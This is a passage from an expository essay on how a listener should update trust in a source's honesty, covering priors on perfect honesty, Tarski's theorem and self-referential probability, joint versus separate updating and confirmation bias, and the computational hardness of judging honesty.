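With m = 1 this is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century to calculate the probability that the sun would rise tomorrow. After 100 claims have been checked and found true, the probability that the next claim is true is 101/102, or about 0.99. The probability that the next 100 are all true is 101/201, just over a half. For the next million it is about one in 10,000, and for all future claims it is zero, so however long the source's true record, the listener remains certain that the source would eventually say something false if he talked forever.

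Under a more confident starting distribution, 19x¹⁸, which has a mean of 0.95, the probability that the next 100 claims are all true after 100 checked truths is still only 119/219, or about 0.54, and the probability that all future claims are true is still zero. The probability of m truths in a row is the average of xᵐ. Because xᵐ shrinks towards zero as m grows for every x below 1, the average does too, unless the distribution gives positive probability to x being exactly 1.

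Carnap's systems of inductive logic also gave probability zero to any universal law in an infinite world. He replied that an engineer relies on a law of physics only for the bridges he will build. Similarly, a listener who expects a few dozen more claims from her source could rely on its honesty only for those claims. This reply is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a source reciting theorems will ever say something false.

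Suppose, then, that the listener puts a 1% lump on perfect honesty and spreads the other 99% evenly over x. A perfectly honest source passes n checks with certainty, and the spread-out part gives this a probability of 1/(n + 1), so her credence in perfect honesty becomes

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/(n + 1))

| Checked truths | Next 100 all true, no lump | Next 100 all true, with lump | All future claims true, with lump |
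|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 999 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 9,999 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

How fast the lump grows depends on how the rest of the probability is distributed. If the other 99% follows the density 19x¹⁸, the probability of perfect honesty reaches 50% after 1,862 checked truths, because a source who is merely very honest would also pass most of the checks.

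Once a listener finds that one of a source's claims is false, her probability that he is perfectly honest falls permanently to zero, but she can still believe that he is rarely wrong. If he makes one false claim after 999 true ones, she still expects his next claim to be true with probability 1,000/1,002.

A surprising claim that she cannot check lowers her trust, as the wolf report did. Suppose that after 99 checked truths she asks him about a claim she considers 0.001 likely, and he says it is true. Her credence in the claim rises to about 0.17, compared with 0.09 without the lump. Her credence in his perfect honesty falls from 0.50 to about 0.08.

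The figures in the table also assume that the claims she checks are a fair sample of all his claims, since the model uses the same x for every claim. A source who tells the truth wherever she can check and lies everywhere else would pass the same checks. If she gives that hypothesis its own lump of prior probability, no number of successful checks will change its odds relative to perfect honesty.

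### Whether anything should have probability 0 or 1

Many statisticians advise against giving probability 0 or 1 to anything that could turn out either way, since conditioning can never change such a probability. The philosophical version of this advice is regularity, the principle that only necessary truths should have probability 1. Regularity would rule out both the complete-trust rule, under which the source is certain never to err, and the smooth prior, under which he is certain to err eventually. The lump satisfies regularity, at least for perfect honesty.

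In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) report that most philosophers reject regularity as a requirement of rationality. They note that it seems natural to give probability 1 to a simple observation, although what one observed might have been otherwise. The listener gave probability 1 to the result each time she checked a claim. If she stops doing this, a failed check no longer rules out perfect honesty. Suppose that each check has one chance in 1,000 of giving the wrong answer, and the source passes 999 checks and fails the next. The failure lowers her credence in perfect honesty from 0.91 to about 0.83, because her own mistakes would produce about one failure in a thousand even if the source were perfectly honest.

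Ordinary probabilities also can't fully satisfy regularity. At most ten values of x can have a probability of 1/10 or more, and at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more. The same reasoning applies to every smaller threshold, so almost every value must have probability zero. The listener therefore has to choose which values get a positive probability. She has a better reason to choose x = 1 than x = 0.7316, because she can think of ways in which a source might never be wrong, such as saying only what he has proved.

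Some defenders of regularity give the remaining values infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. This would keep perfect honesty possible, but the listener could never come to believe it. If the distribution over the other values is flat, n checked truths multiply the odds of perfect honesty by n + 1, which leaves them infinitesimal for any finite n.

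### One sentence about everything the source says

So far x = 1 has meant "everything he says is true" because the model's builder defined it that way. A reasoner who assigns credences to sentences, such as one who thinks about arithmetic, needs a sentence that expresses this hypothesis. If the source can make only three claims, A, B and C, she can write "if he says A, then A", do the same for B and C, and join the three sentences with "and". If he might say anything, she needs something like "for every sentence s, if he says s, then s is true".

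The first half is no obstacle. Gödel showed how to give every sentence a code number, so a language that can talk about numbers can talk about its own sentences. The trouble comes from "is true". Whatever the sentence φ may be, the word should satisfy

True('φ') if and only if φ

where 'φ' is the code of φ. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no language can do this for itself. As Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, puts the theorem, a consistent formal system with a minimum of expressive power cannot contain a truth predicate that applies to its own sentences. The proof uses a version of the liar paradox. In such a system one can construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "'G' is not true". The condition on "true" makes G equivalent to "'G' is true" as well, which is a contradiction.

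The listener can still use the complete-trust rule, because each instance mentions one particular X and can be stated without the word "true". But she lacks a sentence that holds exactly when every instance does. As a partial substitute, she can add a new symbol H to her language, with the axiom "if H, and he says φ, then φ" for each φ. She can then give H a prior probability and update on what he says. But H may be false even when he never errs, because no axiom lets her deduce H from his record.

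If the source's language is rich enough, there is also a true sentence that he cannot say if he is perfectly honest. Let K be a sentence equivalent to "the source never says 'K'". If he said K, K would be false. A perfectly honest source therefore never says K, so K is true.

Tarski's theorem allows a language to have a truth predicate for part of itself. If the source talks only about gates, wolves and coins, the listener can use a word "true" that applies to sentences on those subjects but not to sentences containing that word. This excludes the liar sentence. The usual way to cover more sentences is a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate for the one below.

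Arithmetic can define truth for limited classes of its own sentences. Logicians sort these sentences into levels by counting how often they switch between "for every number" and "there is a number". For each level, some formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of that level. Higher levels need more complicated formulas, and no single formula covers them all. One low level includes every sentence of the form "this program eventually stops". The listener can therefore write "everything he says has this form and is true" without violating Tarski's theorem, although she may have no way of finding out whether a given program stops.

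The same obstacle applies to whole sets of credences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) discusses a framework by Gaifman and Marc Snir in which every true statement of pure arithmetic has probability 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define those probabilities, another could define arithmetical truth as having probability 1, which Tarski proved impossible. Gaifman and Snir therefore require a definition only for the probabilities of elementary empirical sentences, which ascribe observable properties to numbered individuals.

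### Claims about the listener's own credences

A source can also make statements about his listener's beliefs. Suppose he says, "After hearing this, you will not be certain of it." A listener who follows the complete-trust rule becomes certain, which makes the statement false. If she can foresee this, the rule requires her to give probability 0 to his ever saying it. A perfectly honest source would indeed not say it to her. He could say it truthfully to a more guarded listener, but that listener could not become certain of it without making it false.

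Cieśliński and colleagues study credences that apply to statements about those same credences. Their listener gives probability 1 to whatever she can prove, including facts about her own credences. Suppose she also accepts that anything with probability 1 is true, and let L be equivalent to "L does not have probability 1". If L had probability 1, it would be true, and so would not have probability 1. She concludes that L does not have probability 1. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so she has proved L and must give it probability 1, which is a contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues avoid it by giving up the principle that every statement with probability 1 is true. Regularity implies that principle, so this is a further argument against regularity for anyone who wants credences of this kind.

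Even then, the listener cannot fully know her own probabilities. If she adds the axiom "whenever I give a statement probability 1, I give probability 1 to the fact that I do", a similar argument leads to a contradiction. The axiom can still be true of her as long as she does not adopt it.

They also raise a question closely related to complete trust. Suppose the source is the listener's own proof system, so that "the source says X" becomes "X is provable". They ask whether a consistent system that extends their axioms could prove that P(X | X is provable) = 1 for every X whose provability has a probability above zero. As far as they knew in 2022, nobody had settled this. They did show that no such system can prove the more direct statement that everything it proves has probability 1.

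### Probability in place of truth

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a different way around Tarski's theorem in 2013. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the result a "loophole". Although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a symbol P for the credences that a reasoner assigns to the language's sentences, including those that contain P.

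The listener's credences have to be coherent, meaning that the possible interpretations of the language can be weighted so that her credence in each sentence equals the total weight of the interpretations in which it is true. Her beliefs about her own credences should also be accurate, and the natural requirement is that her credence in φ lies strictly between a and b if and only if she is certain that it does. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why no coherent credences can meet this requirement. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "my credence in G is below 1". If her credence in G is below 1, she is certain that it is, so she is certain of G and her credence is 1. If her credence in G is 1, she is certain that it is below 1, and the requirement then makes it below 1.

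Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction. If the listener's credence lies strictly between a and b, she is certain that it does, but the reverse need not hold. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* with the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the listener's credence were above 0.3, she would be certain that it was, and therefore certain that the statement was false, so her credence would be 0. If it were below 0.3, she would be certain that the statement was true, so her credence would be 1. Her credence must therefore be exactly 0.3. She can then be sure that it lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but not on which side of 0.3 it falls. She assigns probability 0.3 to its being slightly below 0.3, which equals her credence in the statement.

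The proof that such credences exist starts from any coherent set of credences and lists every statement of the form "P('φ') is between a and b" that is true of that set. It then takes all the coherent sets that assign probability 1 to everything on the list. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one set assigns probability 1 to everything on its own list, but gives no method for calculating such a set.

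This predicate does not supply the missing sentence about honesty. The listener can write "for every s, if he says s, then P('s') is above 0.999", but that sentence describes her opinions. It means that he tells her only what she already believes. If the neighbour truthfully reports a wolf while her credence in it is 0.01, the sentence is false even though he has made no mistake.

A reasoner can come closer by keeping a separate word for truth and loosening the condition on it. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2018) constructs probabilities that satisfy Leitgeb's Probabilistic Convention T, under which a sentence and the statement that it is true have the same probability. The construction uses the revision theory of truth, which starts with a guess about which sentences are true and repeatedly corrects it. The guess settles at once for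 a sentence about wolves but changes at every correction for the liar sentence. Giving the liar sentence a probability of 1/2 satisfies the convention.

However, giving a sentence and the statement that it is true equal probabilities is a weaker condition than Tarski's. The liar sentence and the statement that it is true can each have a probability of 1/2, but they never both hold. A listener who accepted that everything the source says is "true" in this sense could rely on him about wolves, but not about sentences like the liar. *How to express self-referential probability* takes a different approach, in which some self-referential sentences have only a range of probabilities, but it likewise argues that a truth predicate should be used to move between a sentence and its name.

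The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a reasoner with the credences Christiano and his co-authors describe must give probability 0 to the statement that those credences are coherent and obey the reflection principle. Its author had hoped that the reasoner could give this statement a small positive probability and then gain confidence by conditioning on it. Because she gives it probability 0, the complete-trust rule would require her to be certain that a perfectly honest source will never tell her this fact about herself, although he could.

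Kakutani's theorem also leaves open whether the listener could describe these credences in her own language. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* takes up Christiano's question of whether a formula could define credences that are right about the probabilities the formula itself assigns. "Limit-computable" means that a program can print, for each credence, a series of guesses that converges to the right value. The program need not indicate how close its latest guess is, so a listener who stopped it to act on that guess could not tell how far off she might be.

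## Updating trust and belief separately

A source's first report on a claim changes both the listener's credence in the claim and her trust in the source, and it makes the two depend on each other. She has to remember that dependence to update correctly when the source reports on the same claim again. A listener who follows many subjects and many sources soon has too many dependencies to remember.

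### How one report links belief and trust

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source either always answers correctly or answers at random. Suppose a driver asks a stranger whether a bridge is closed. She assigns a probability of 0.5 to the bridge being closed, 0.5 to the stranger being reliable, and 0.5 to a random answer being yes. The four combinations (closed or open, reliable or random) therefore each start with a probability of 0.25.

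He says yes. A reliable source would never say this about an open bridge, so the probability of that combination drops to 0. The probabilities of the two combinations with a randomizer halve, because a randomizer says yes only half the time. After rescaling, the driver's credence that the bridge is closed is 0.75, and her trust is still 0.5.

If credence and trust were still independent, she could find the probability of any combination by multiplying the two totals. The results would be wrong in every row:

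| Combination | Credence after the yes | Product of the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, reliable | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Open, reliable | 0 | 0.125 |
| Closed, random | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Open, random | 0.250 | 0.125 |

In joint updating, the listener keeps the middle column and applies the next report to it. In separate updating, she keeps only the totals, 0.75 and 0.5, and rebuilds the combinations by multiplication when the next report comes. Multiplying brings back the possibility that the stranger is reliable and the bridge is open, which his answer had ruled out. It also halves the probability that he is answering at random and the bridge is open, a possibility that should keep her credence lower.

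Suppose she asks him three more times, and he says yes, yes and no.

| Report | Joint: credence | Joint: trust | Separate: credence | Separate: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Yes | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| No | 0.50 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

After three yeses, separate updating has made her too sure that the bridge is closed and left her with too little trust in the stranger. Its errors are worse after the fourth answer, which contradicts the other three and so shows that he is sometimes wrong. Joint updating takes her trust to 0 and returns her credence about the bridge to its starting value. With separate updating, she still thinks the bridge is probably closed and assigns a probability of 0.13 to his never being wrong.

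Separate updating can fail in the same way when she checks his claim against the facts. Suppose that after the three yeses she drives to the bridge and finds it open. With joint updating, her trust falls from 0.80 to 0, because every combination in which he was reliable had the bridge closed. With separate updating, it stays at 0.73 unless she remembers what he told her and reconsiders her trust in light of it. This matters for the hypothesis that he is perfectly honest, because a single false claim should refute it.

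Separate updating also makes the order of the reports matter. If the stranger says no first and then yes three times, the driver ends with a credence of 0.80 and trust of 0.40, compared with 0.85 and 0.13 in the original order. Joint updating gives a credence of 0.50 and trust of 0 in either order.

### What it costs to remember

With one bridge and one stranger, joint updating takes four numbers instead of two, which is manageable, but dependencies spread as claims and sources are added. If the stranger also says that the ferry is running, the driver's credences about the bridge and the ferry become linked through her trust in him, so finding the bridge open should make her doubt that the ferry is running. If a second person then talks about the ferry and the weather, her credences about the weather and that person's reliability become linked to these as well.

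Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, calculate how quickly the full table grows. For *n* questions with *k* possible answers each, it has *k*ⁿ entries. For 300 yes-or-no questions that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A listener who treats all 300 questions as independent needs only 600 entries. Statisticians call this a mean-field approximation, and keeping each question's totals loses the least information, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As a compromise, she could sort the questions into 30 groups of ten and remember only the dependencies within each group, which takes 30 × 1,024, or 30,720 entries.

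She often doesn't need a full table, however. Suppose one source makes 300 claims on unrelated subjects, linked only through his reliability. She can store her trust in him and, for each claim, her credence in it if he is reliable and her credence if he is not. These 601 numbers hold all the information in the full table. The shortcut helps less when many sources talk about overlapping subjects, and in the worst case exact calculation becomes intractable. Pilgrim and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for a listener who, like most people, has many acquaintances with opinions on the same things. They accept that people probably remember some dependencies. They cite research on source confusion, in which people keep a belief but misremember where they got it, as evidence that links between beliefs and their sources are among those that get lost.

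### Tests with simulated listeners

A listener can avoid the problem by finding out whether each claim was true. Her credence in the claim is then settled, and only her trust in the source changes. This is outcome-based trust, and the listener who checked 99 claims before deciding how far to believe in perfect honesty was using it. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, point out that it assumes outcomes are known for certain, which is rarer than it seems. Even with a pregnancy test, nobody observes the pregnancy directly, only a belly or, later, a baby. Von Sydow and colleagues still find the distinction between outcome-based and belief-based trust useful in practice, because people can be far more certain whether a woman was pregnant than whether most of what they hear is true.

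When the listener cannot check, she can rely only on expectation-based trust, and separate updating can then mislead her. It might still work well enough, since machine learning methods that wrongly assume independence often perform surprisingly well. Experiments are needed to determine how much accuracy she loses.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested separate updating on simulated listeners. In each run, a program set a hypothesis as true or false and then generated ten reports about it from a single source. The first listener used Olsson's rules to update her trust and her belief separately after each report. These rules allow reliability to range from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). She started with a credence of 0.5 in the hypothesis and a distribution over reliability with a mean of two-thirds. A second listener kept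 her trust fixed at 0.66, and a third knew the source's true reliability. The study covered every pairing of 21 reliabilities with 21 base rates (the proportion of runs in which the hypothesis was true), with 1,000 runs for each of the 441 pairs. Each listener's score was the squared difference between her final credence and the truth.

Revising trust brought almost no gain in accuracy. Von Sydow and colleagues report that the listener who revised her trust did slightly worse than the one who never did whenever the source was right more than half the time, and they describe the results as disastrous. They later added a listener who updated trust and belief separately by Bovens and Hartmann's rules, and her accuracy was almost identical to that of Olsson's listener.

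The listener who knew the source's true reliability could reverse a liar's reports, but none of the others could handle a source who was usually or always wrong. Bovens and Hartmann's listener cannot represent such a source. Olsson's listener can, but she never recognised him because she could judge him only by his consistency. A constant liar is as consistent as a constant truth-teller, and a listener who starts mildly trusting takes his first few reports as true and then finds that the later ones agree with them. Starting with a mean trust of 0.5 does not help, because Olsson's listener then learns nothing about the hypothesis.

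Results improved when the listeners knew the base rate and used it as their starting credence. If hypotheses of a certain kind are almost never true, a source who keeps affirming them shows that he is unreliable. With extreme base rates, Olsson's listener ended with trust close to the source's true reliability, and she was more accurate about bad sources than Bovens and Hartmann's listener or the one with fixed trust. But large errors remained over much of the range, and when sources were good and base rates extreme, knowing the base rate made Olsson's listener less accurate.

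For example, suppose the hypothesis has a one-in-twenty chance of being true, it is in fact true, and an honest source repeatedly says so. Olsson's listener starts with a credence of 0.05 and the same trust as in the simulations, 0.67. After two yeses her credence has risen to 0.10, but her trust has fallen to 0.43. She now thinks he is wrong more often than right, so his third yes lowers her credence to 0.08, and every further yes lowers it again. The listener with fixed trust reaches about 0.30 after three yeses and 0.98 after ten. A listener who had the same priors as Olsson's but updated trust and belief jointly would reach 0.17 after three and 0.37 after ten. Her credence rises with every yes, but slowly, because she takes into account that he might be a liar.

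Von Sydow and colleagues then simulated groups of 50 listeners over 50 rounds. Each listener sometimes received evidence from the world, and in half the simulations also heard from neighbours who had become confident enough to speak. The hypothesis was always true. Without conversation, listeners who revised their trust did about as well as those who kept it fixed, or slightly better. With conversation, the revisers moved towards the truth faster at first. When the evidence was only 66% reliable, listeners with fixed trust later overtook them, because some groups of revisers had split into camps with opposite beliefs. Each camp had come to treat the other's statements as evidence for the opposite, although no listener had a motive to disagree. Von Sydow and colleagues also argue from the mathematics, without a simulation, that an isolated listener with fixed trust should do better than all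 the others in the very long run, because she will eventually converge on the truth and the split groups may not.

### Whether learned trust does any work

Joint updating would avoid the errors that come from forgetting dependencies. But in their later comparison of the two models, the same researchers argued that a listener who updates jointly is not really learning how reliable her sources are. Her starting trust and the list of reports determine her final credence, which is the same whether the reports come one at a time or all at once. The trust she works out along the way therefore seems to have no influence on what she ends up believing. They also thought the method unrealistic, because she would have to remember every report and start again from her original priors whenever a new one arrived.

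Pilgrim and colleagues reply that the driver can carry the joint distribution forward instead. After three yeses, she needs to remember only four probabilities: 0.8 for closed and reliable, 0 for open and reliable, and 0.1 for each combination with a randomizer. Updating these on the next report gives exactly the same result as reprocessing all four reports from the start.

This answers the complaint about memory in small cases and weakens the complaint about learning. The argument that trust is redundant because her priors and the reports determine it would apply equally to her credence about the bridge. What she has learned about the stranger is also useful when he changes the subject. If he says that the ferry is running, and her credence in this was 0.5, her trust of 0.8 raises it to 0.90. The same report from someone new, whom she trusts to degree 0.5, would raise it only to 0.75. For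 a first report on a new subject, her total trust is all she needs, so multiplying the two totals gives the right answer. Separate updating goes wrong when a source returns to a subject, or when the listener later learns something about a subject he has already discussed.

The researchers had a further worry that Pilgrim and colleagues' reply does not remove. Prior credences in a hypothesis usually matter less as evidence builds up, but a prior about reliability may not. Suppose the listener gives a probability of 0.9 to the source always telling the truth and 0.1 to his always lying, with a credence of 0.5 in what he says. If she updates trust and belief jointly, his first yes takes her credence to 0.9 and later ones leave it there, because a truth-teller and a liar would both repeat themselves. If she updates them separately, two yeses take her to 0.99 and three to 0.9998. The rise above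 0.9 comes entirely from hearing the same answer again. Joint updating avoids this mistake, but she will need evidence from somewhere else to get past 0.9.

### Confirmation bias from forgotten links

Pilgrim and colleagues propose that people update trust and belief separately, and that this causes much of confirmation bias. Their model is called BIASR, short for "Bayesian updating with an Independence Approximation and Source Reliability". In this model, a reliable source is right 75% of the time and an unreliable one 50%. After each report, the listener updates their credences in the claim and in the source's reliability together, but then treats the two as independent when the next report arrives. The bias results from this shortcut, which saves memory, whereas earlier explanations often built the bias in directly, for example by discounting unwelcome evidence by a fixed factor.

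The table gives results for three kinds of listener, calculated with these probabilities for three reports from each source. Trust in every source starts at 0.5.

| Case | Fixed trust | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence from 0.8, after three yeses | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Credence from 0.8, after three noes | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Trust in the source of those yeses | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
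| Trust in the source of those noes | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Credence from 0.8, after three noes from one source and three yeses from another | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Credence from 0.2, after the same six reports | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Credence from 0.5, after three yeses from one source and three noes from another | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

*Biased evaluation* means judging a source more harshly when he disagrees with one's own view. Many psychologists consider this reasonable, since an unlikely claim is some evidence that its source is unreliable. Both joint and separate updating produce this bias, but separate updating creates a wider gap in trust between a source who agrees and one who disagrees.

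*Biased assimilation* means giving too much weight to welcome evidence and too little to unwelcome evidence. Pilgrim and colleagues measure it using joint updating as the baseline. The listener who updates separately ends with a higher credence in her favoured hypothesis than the joint updater after either three yeses or three noes. The differences are small in this example, but they grow as sources and reports accumulate.

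*Attitude polarisation* occurs when the same evidence moves two people's beliefs further apart. In the best-known demonstration, a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed students a mixed set of studies on capital punishment, and supporters and opponents each reported becoming more convinced of their original view. Other researchers have shown that joint updating can also produce polarisation, but only if the two people differ in some further belief, such as how far they trust scientists. In BIASR they need only differ about the hypothesis. The listener who starts at 0.8 dismisses the first source and welcomes the second, and the listener who starts at 0.2 does the reverse.

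*Belief perseverance* is the tendency of early evidence to keep influencing belief despite later evidence against it. In the last row of the table, the yeses and noes should cancel. But the listener already leans towards yes by the time the second source speaks, so she doubts him, and his noes don't fully return her to her original belief.

Explaining *confirmation bias in the choice of sources* requires the extra assumption that the listener has time for only one source and picks the one she expects to learn most from. She expects to learn little from a source she believes is a randomizer, so once she distrusts the source who disagrees with her, she prefers the one who agrees. This preference is slight with joint updating, where she expects to learn nearly as much from either source, and much stronger in BIASR.

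Pilgrim and colleagues found these effects over a wide range of probabilities, but they do not claim that people use their exact model. A persistent source eventually persuades a listener who suspects, at worst, that he talks at random. But if she also allows that he may usually be wrong, her trust in him can fall towards zero as he keeps contradicting her.

Listeners may also save effort in other ways. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026) describes a reader with three limits. She can follow only so many layers of a speaker's intentions, reduces detailed prior beliefs to rough ones, and compares a claim with only a few remembered examples, mostly vivid ones. Madhyastha tested simulated readers of this kind on 5,000 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Letting them keep their detailed priors lowered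 the correlation between their credences and the ratings from 0.53 to 0.46, while relaxing either of the other limits made almost no difference.

The depth of reasoning mattered more for the 427 statements that reported somebody else's claim. The average error was 0.45 for readers who ignored the fact that someone was making the claim, 0.51 for those who noticed it but did not ask about that person's motives, and 0.34 for those who did ask. Madhyastha suggests that people with a little training in critical reading may be easier to deceive than people with none, but the test involved no human readers, and Madhyastha describes the paper as work in progress. The model takes the credibility of each source as given, so an implausible claim cannot lower it, and belief and trust never become dependent on each other.

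### How people update

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people revise belief and trust together. Participants rated claims or sources from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made which claim. One unexpected claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict.

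In the first experiment, with 99 people, a reliable source raised ratings of a claim by 1.84 points on average, and an unreliable source lowered them by 0.72. In a repeat with 79 people, the rise was 2.23 and the fall was 1.73. Olsson's model allows for such a fall, but Bovens and Hartmann's does not. Participants rated how convincing a claim was, which is not quite the same as its probability. Motive may also have affected the ratings, since a drug addict has an obvious interest in recommending valium.

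A source's claims also affected how much people trusted it. Among 131 people, an expected claim raised ratings of the source's reliability by 0.45 points, and an unexpected one lowered them by 1.12. When Collins and colleagues repeated the study with 79 other people, the rise was similar, at 0.51, but the fall was only 0.20, which was too small and uncertain to show whether there was an effect.

Their last experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read that a source had made an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated how convincing they found his second claim, which was on another subject. Ratings were 0.64 points higher when the first claim had been expected. A third group read only the second claim. Comparisons with this group were inconclusive, so the experiment could not show whether expected claims build trust, unexpected claims reduce it, or both. It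 also could not show whether people update trust and belief jointly or separately, because both methods give the same result when the source's next claim is on a new subject.

A better test is to vary the order and timing of evidence. If people forget dependencies between one report and the next, they should show more bias when evidence arrives piece by piece than when they consider it all together. Pilgrim and colleagues found two earlier experiments that compared these conditions. In a 2006 study by Carlson, Meloy and Russo, people chose between two restaurants, each with one very attractive feature. Participants preferred the restaurant whose best feature came first when the features appeared one by one, but not when each restaurant's features appeared together on a page. Carlson and colleagues thought an early favourite distorted how people read later information, which does not involve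 trust in a source.

The other experiment, by Redlawsk in 2002, simulated a presidential election. Participants who took in information as it came liked their preferred candidate more after reading something bad about him. Participants who expected to be tested on the information and to have to justify their choice liked him less. Redlawsk attributes this to the second group's stronger motive to be accurate. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that the second group remembered the evidence and weighed it as a whole. To reproduce the first group's reaction in BIASR, they had to change their usual assumption about unreliable sources and assume that such sources are right only 35% of the time, so that bad news from a distrusted source counts in the candidate's favour.

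## When judging honesty is computationally hard

A listener who remembers every dependency between her beliefs may still be unable to calculate, in a reasonable time, how far to trust a source. This can happen even if she has all of the source's answers and an exact model of how honest and dishonest sources behave, and even if the world has only finitely many possible states.

### Five answers about three switches

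Suppose someone sets three switches on or off by tossing a coin for each. The source has seen the switches, but the listener has not. The listener thinks the source is equally likely to be perfectly honest or a randomizer who tosses a coin for each answer. She asks him five questions, and he says yes each time.

| Question | Arrangements that fit every yes so far | Credence that he is honest |
|---|---|---|
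| Is switch 1 on or switch 2 on (or both)? | 6 of 8 | 0.60 |
| Is switch 1 off or switch 3 on? | 4 of 8 | 0.67 |
| Is switch 2 off or switch 3 off? | 2 of 8 | 0.67 |
| Is switch 1 off or switch 2 on? | 1 of 8 | 0.67 |
| Is switch 1 on or switch 3 on? | 0 of 8 | 0 |

Any four of these answers can be true together, but all five cannot. The fifth yes therefore proves that he is not honest, and the listener can discover this only by considering all the answers together. She has eight arrangements to try with three switches, and about 10^30 with 100.

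### Satisfiability

Each question in the table is whether a clause is true. A clause is a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is off" and "switch 3 is on", and it is true if at least one of them holds. A formula is a set of clauses, and it is satisfiable if some arrangement of the switches makes them all true. The satisfiability problem is to find out whether a given formula is satisfiable.

The listener can easily check a proposed arrangement by going through the clauses one by one, but finding one that works may be much harder. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class called NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

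A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard, even when each clause mentions only three switches. Nobody has proved that quick methods for such problems are impossible, but Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) note in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* that the vast majority of computer scientists believe so. A listener with unlimited time could still solve a satisfiability problem by trying every setting of the switches, but even unlimited time would not let them calculate an uncomputable credence.

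### Why judging honesty is at least as hard

Now suppose there are n switches and a formula about them. The listener asks m questions, each about one clause, and covers every clause at least once. The source answers yes every time. Let k be the number of arrangements that satisfy the formula.

An honest source gives these answers only if the real arrangement is one of those k, which has probability k/2^n. A randomizer gives them with probability 1/2^m. If the listener started with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

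P(honest | all yes) = (k/2^n) / (k/2^n + 1/2^m) = k / (k + 2^(n − m))

Suppose she asks ten more questions than there are switches, so that m = n + 10 and the last term is 1/1,024. If no arrangement satisfies the formula, k is 0 and her credence in his honesty should be 0. If even one does, her credence should be at least 1,024/1,025, which is above 0.999. (A formula with more than n + 10 clauses needs more questions, and this only widens the gap.)

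If a quick method could always estimate the correct credence to within 0.49, it would also settle satisfiability, because the formula would have a solution exactly when the estimate was above 0.5. Estimating the source's honesty is therefore NP-hard, even with this much error allowed.

A listener who knew the exact credence p could also calculate how many arrangements satisfy the formula, because k equals 2^(n − m) × p/(1 − p) when p is below 1. Counting solutions belongs to a class called #P ("sharp-P"), which computer scientists believe is much harder than NP, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

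Counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when it is easy to test satisfiability, which is whether the formula has any solution at all. If every clause mentions only two switches, as in the table, a program can test satisfiability in time proportional to the formula's length. But a listener who initially thinks honesty extremely unlikely needs to know roughly how many arrangements fit the answers, because a single one may not be enough to persuade her that the source is honest. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) shows that even approximating the number of solutions is intractable for most kinds of restricted formula, including some whose satisfiability is easy to test.

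The difficulty also depends on what the listener asks. If she then asks for the position of every switch, she can quickly check the source's list against his earlier answers. A contradiction proves he is not honest, while agreement raises the odds of honesty to 2^m to 1, since a randomizer would have had to produce all those yeses by luck.

### One claim and a hundred claims

Suppose the listener had asked only one question, "Do all the clauses hold?", and the source had said yes. Her credence in his honesty should then be q / (q + 1/2), where q is the fraction of arrangements that satisfy the formula. She can estimate q by setting imaginary switches at random 10,000 times and counting how often the formula is true. This puts her credence within 0.01 of the correct value at least 95% of the time, whether there are ten switches or a million. With 100 switches, she can't tell from her sample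 whether the formula has one solution or none, but the difference hardly affects her credence, which should be less than 10^-29 if there is one solution and 0 if there are none.

Each additional yes to a separate question roughly doubles the number of samples she needs. After 20 yeses, she needs more than four billion samples for the same accuracy. If there are 100 switches, 110 yeses and a formula with exactly one solution, she should expect to try about 10^30 arrangements before finding it. At a billion tries a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

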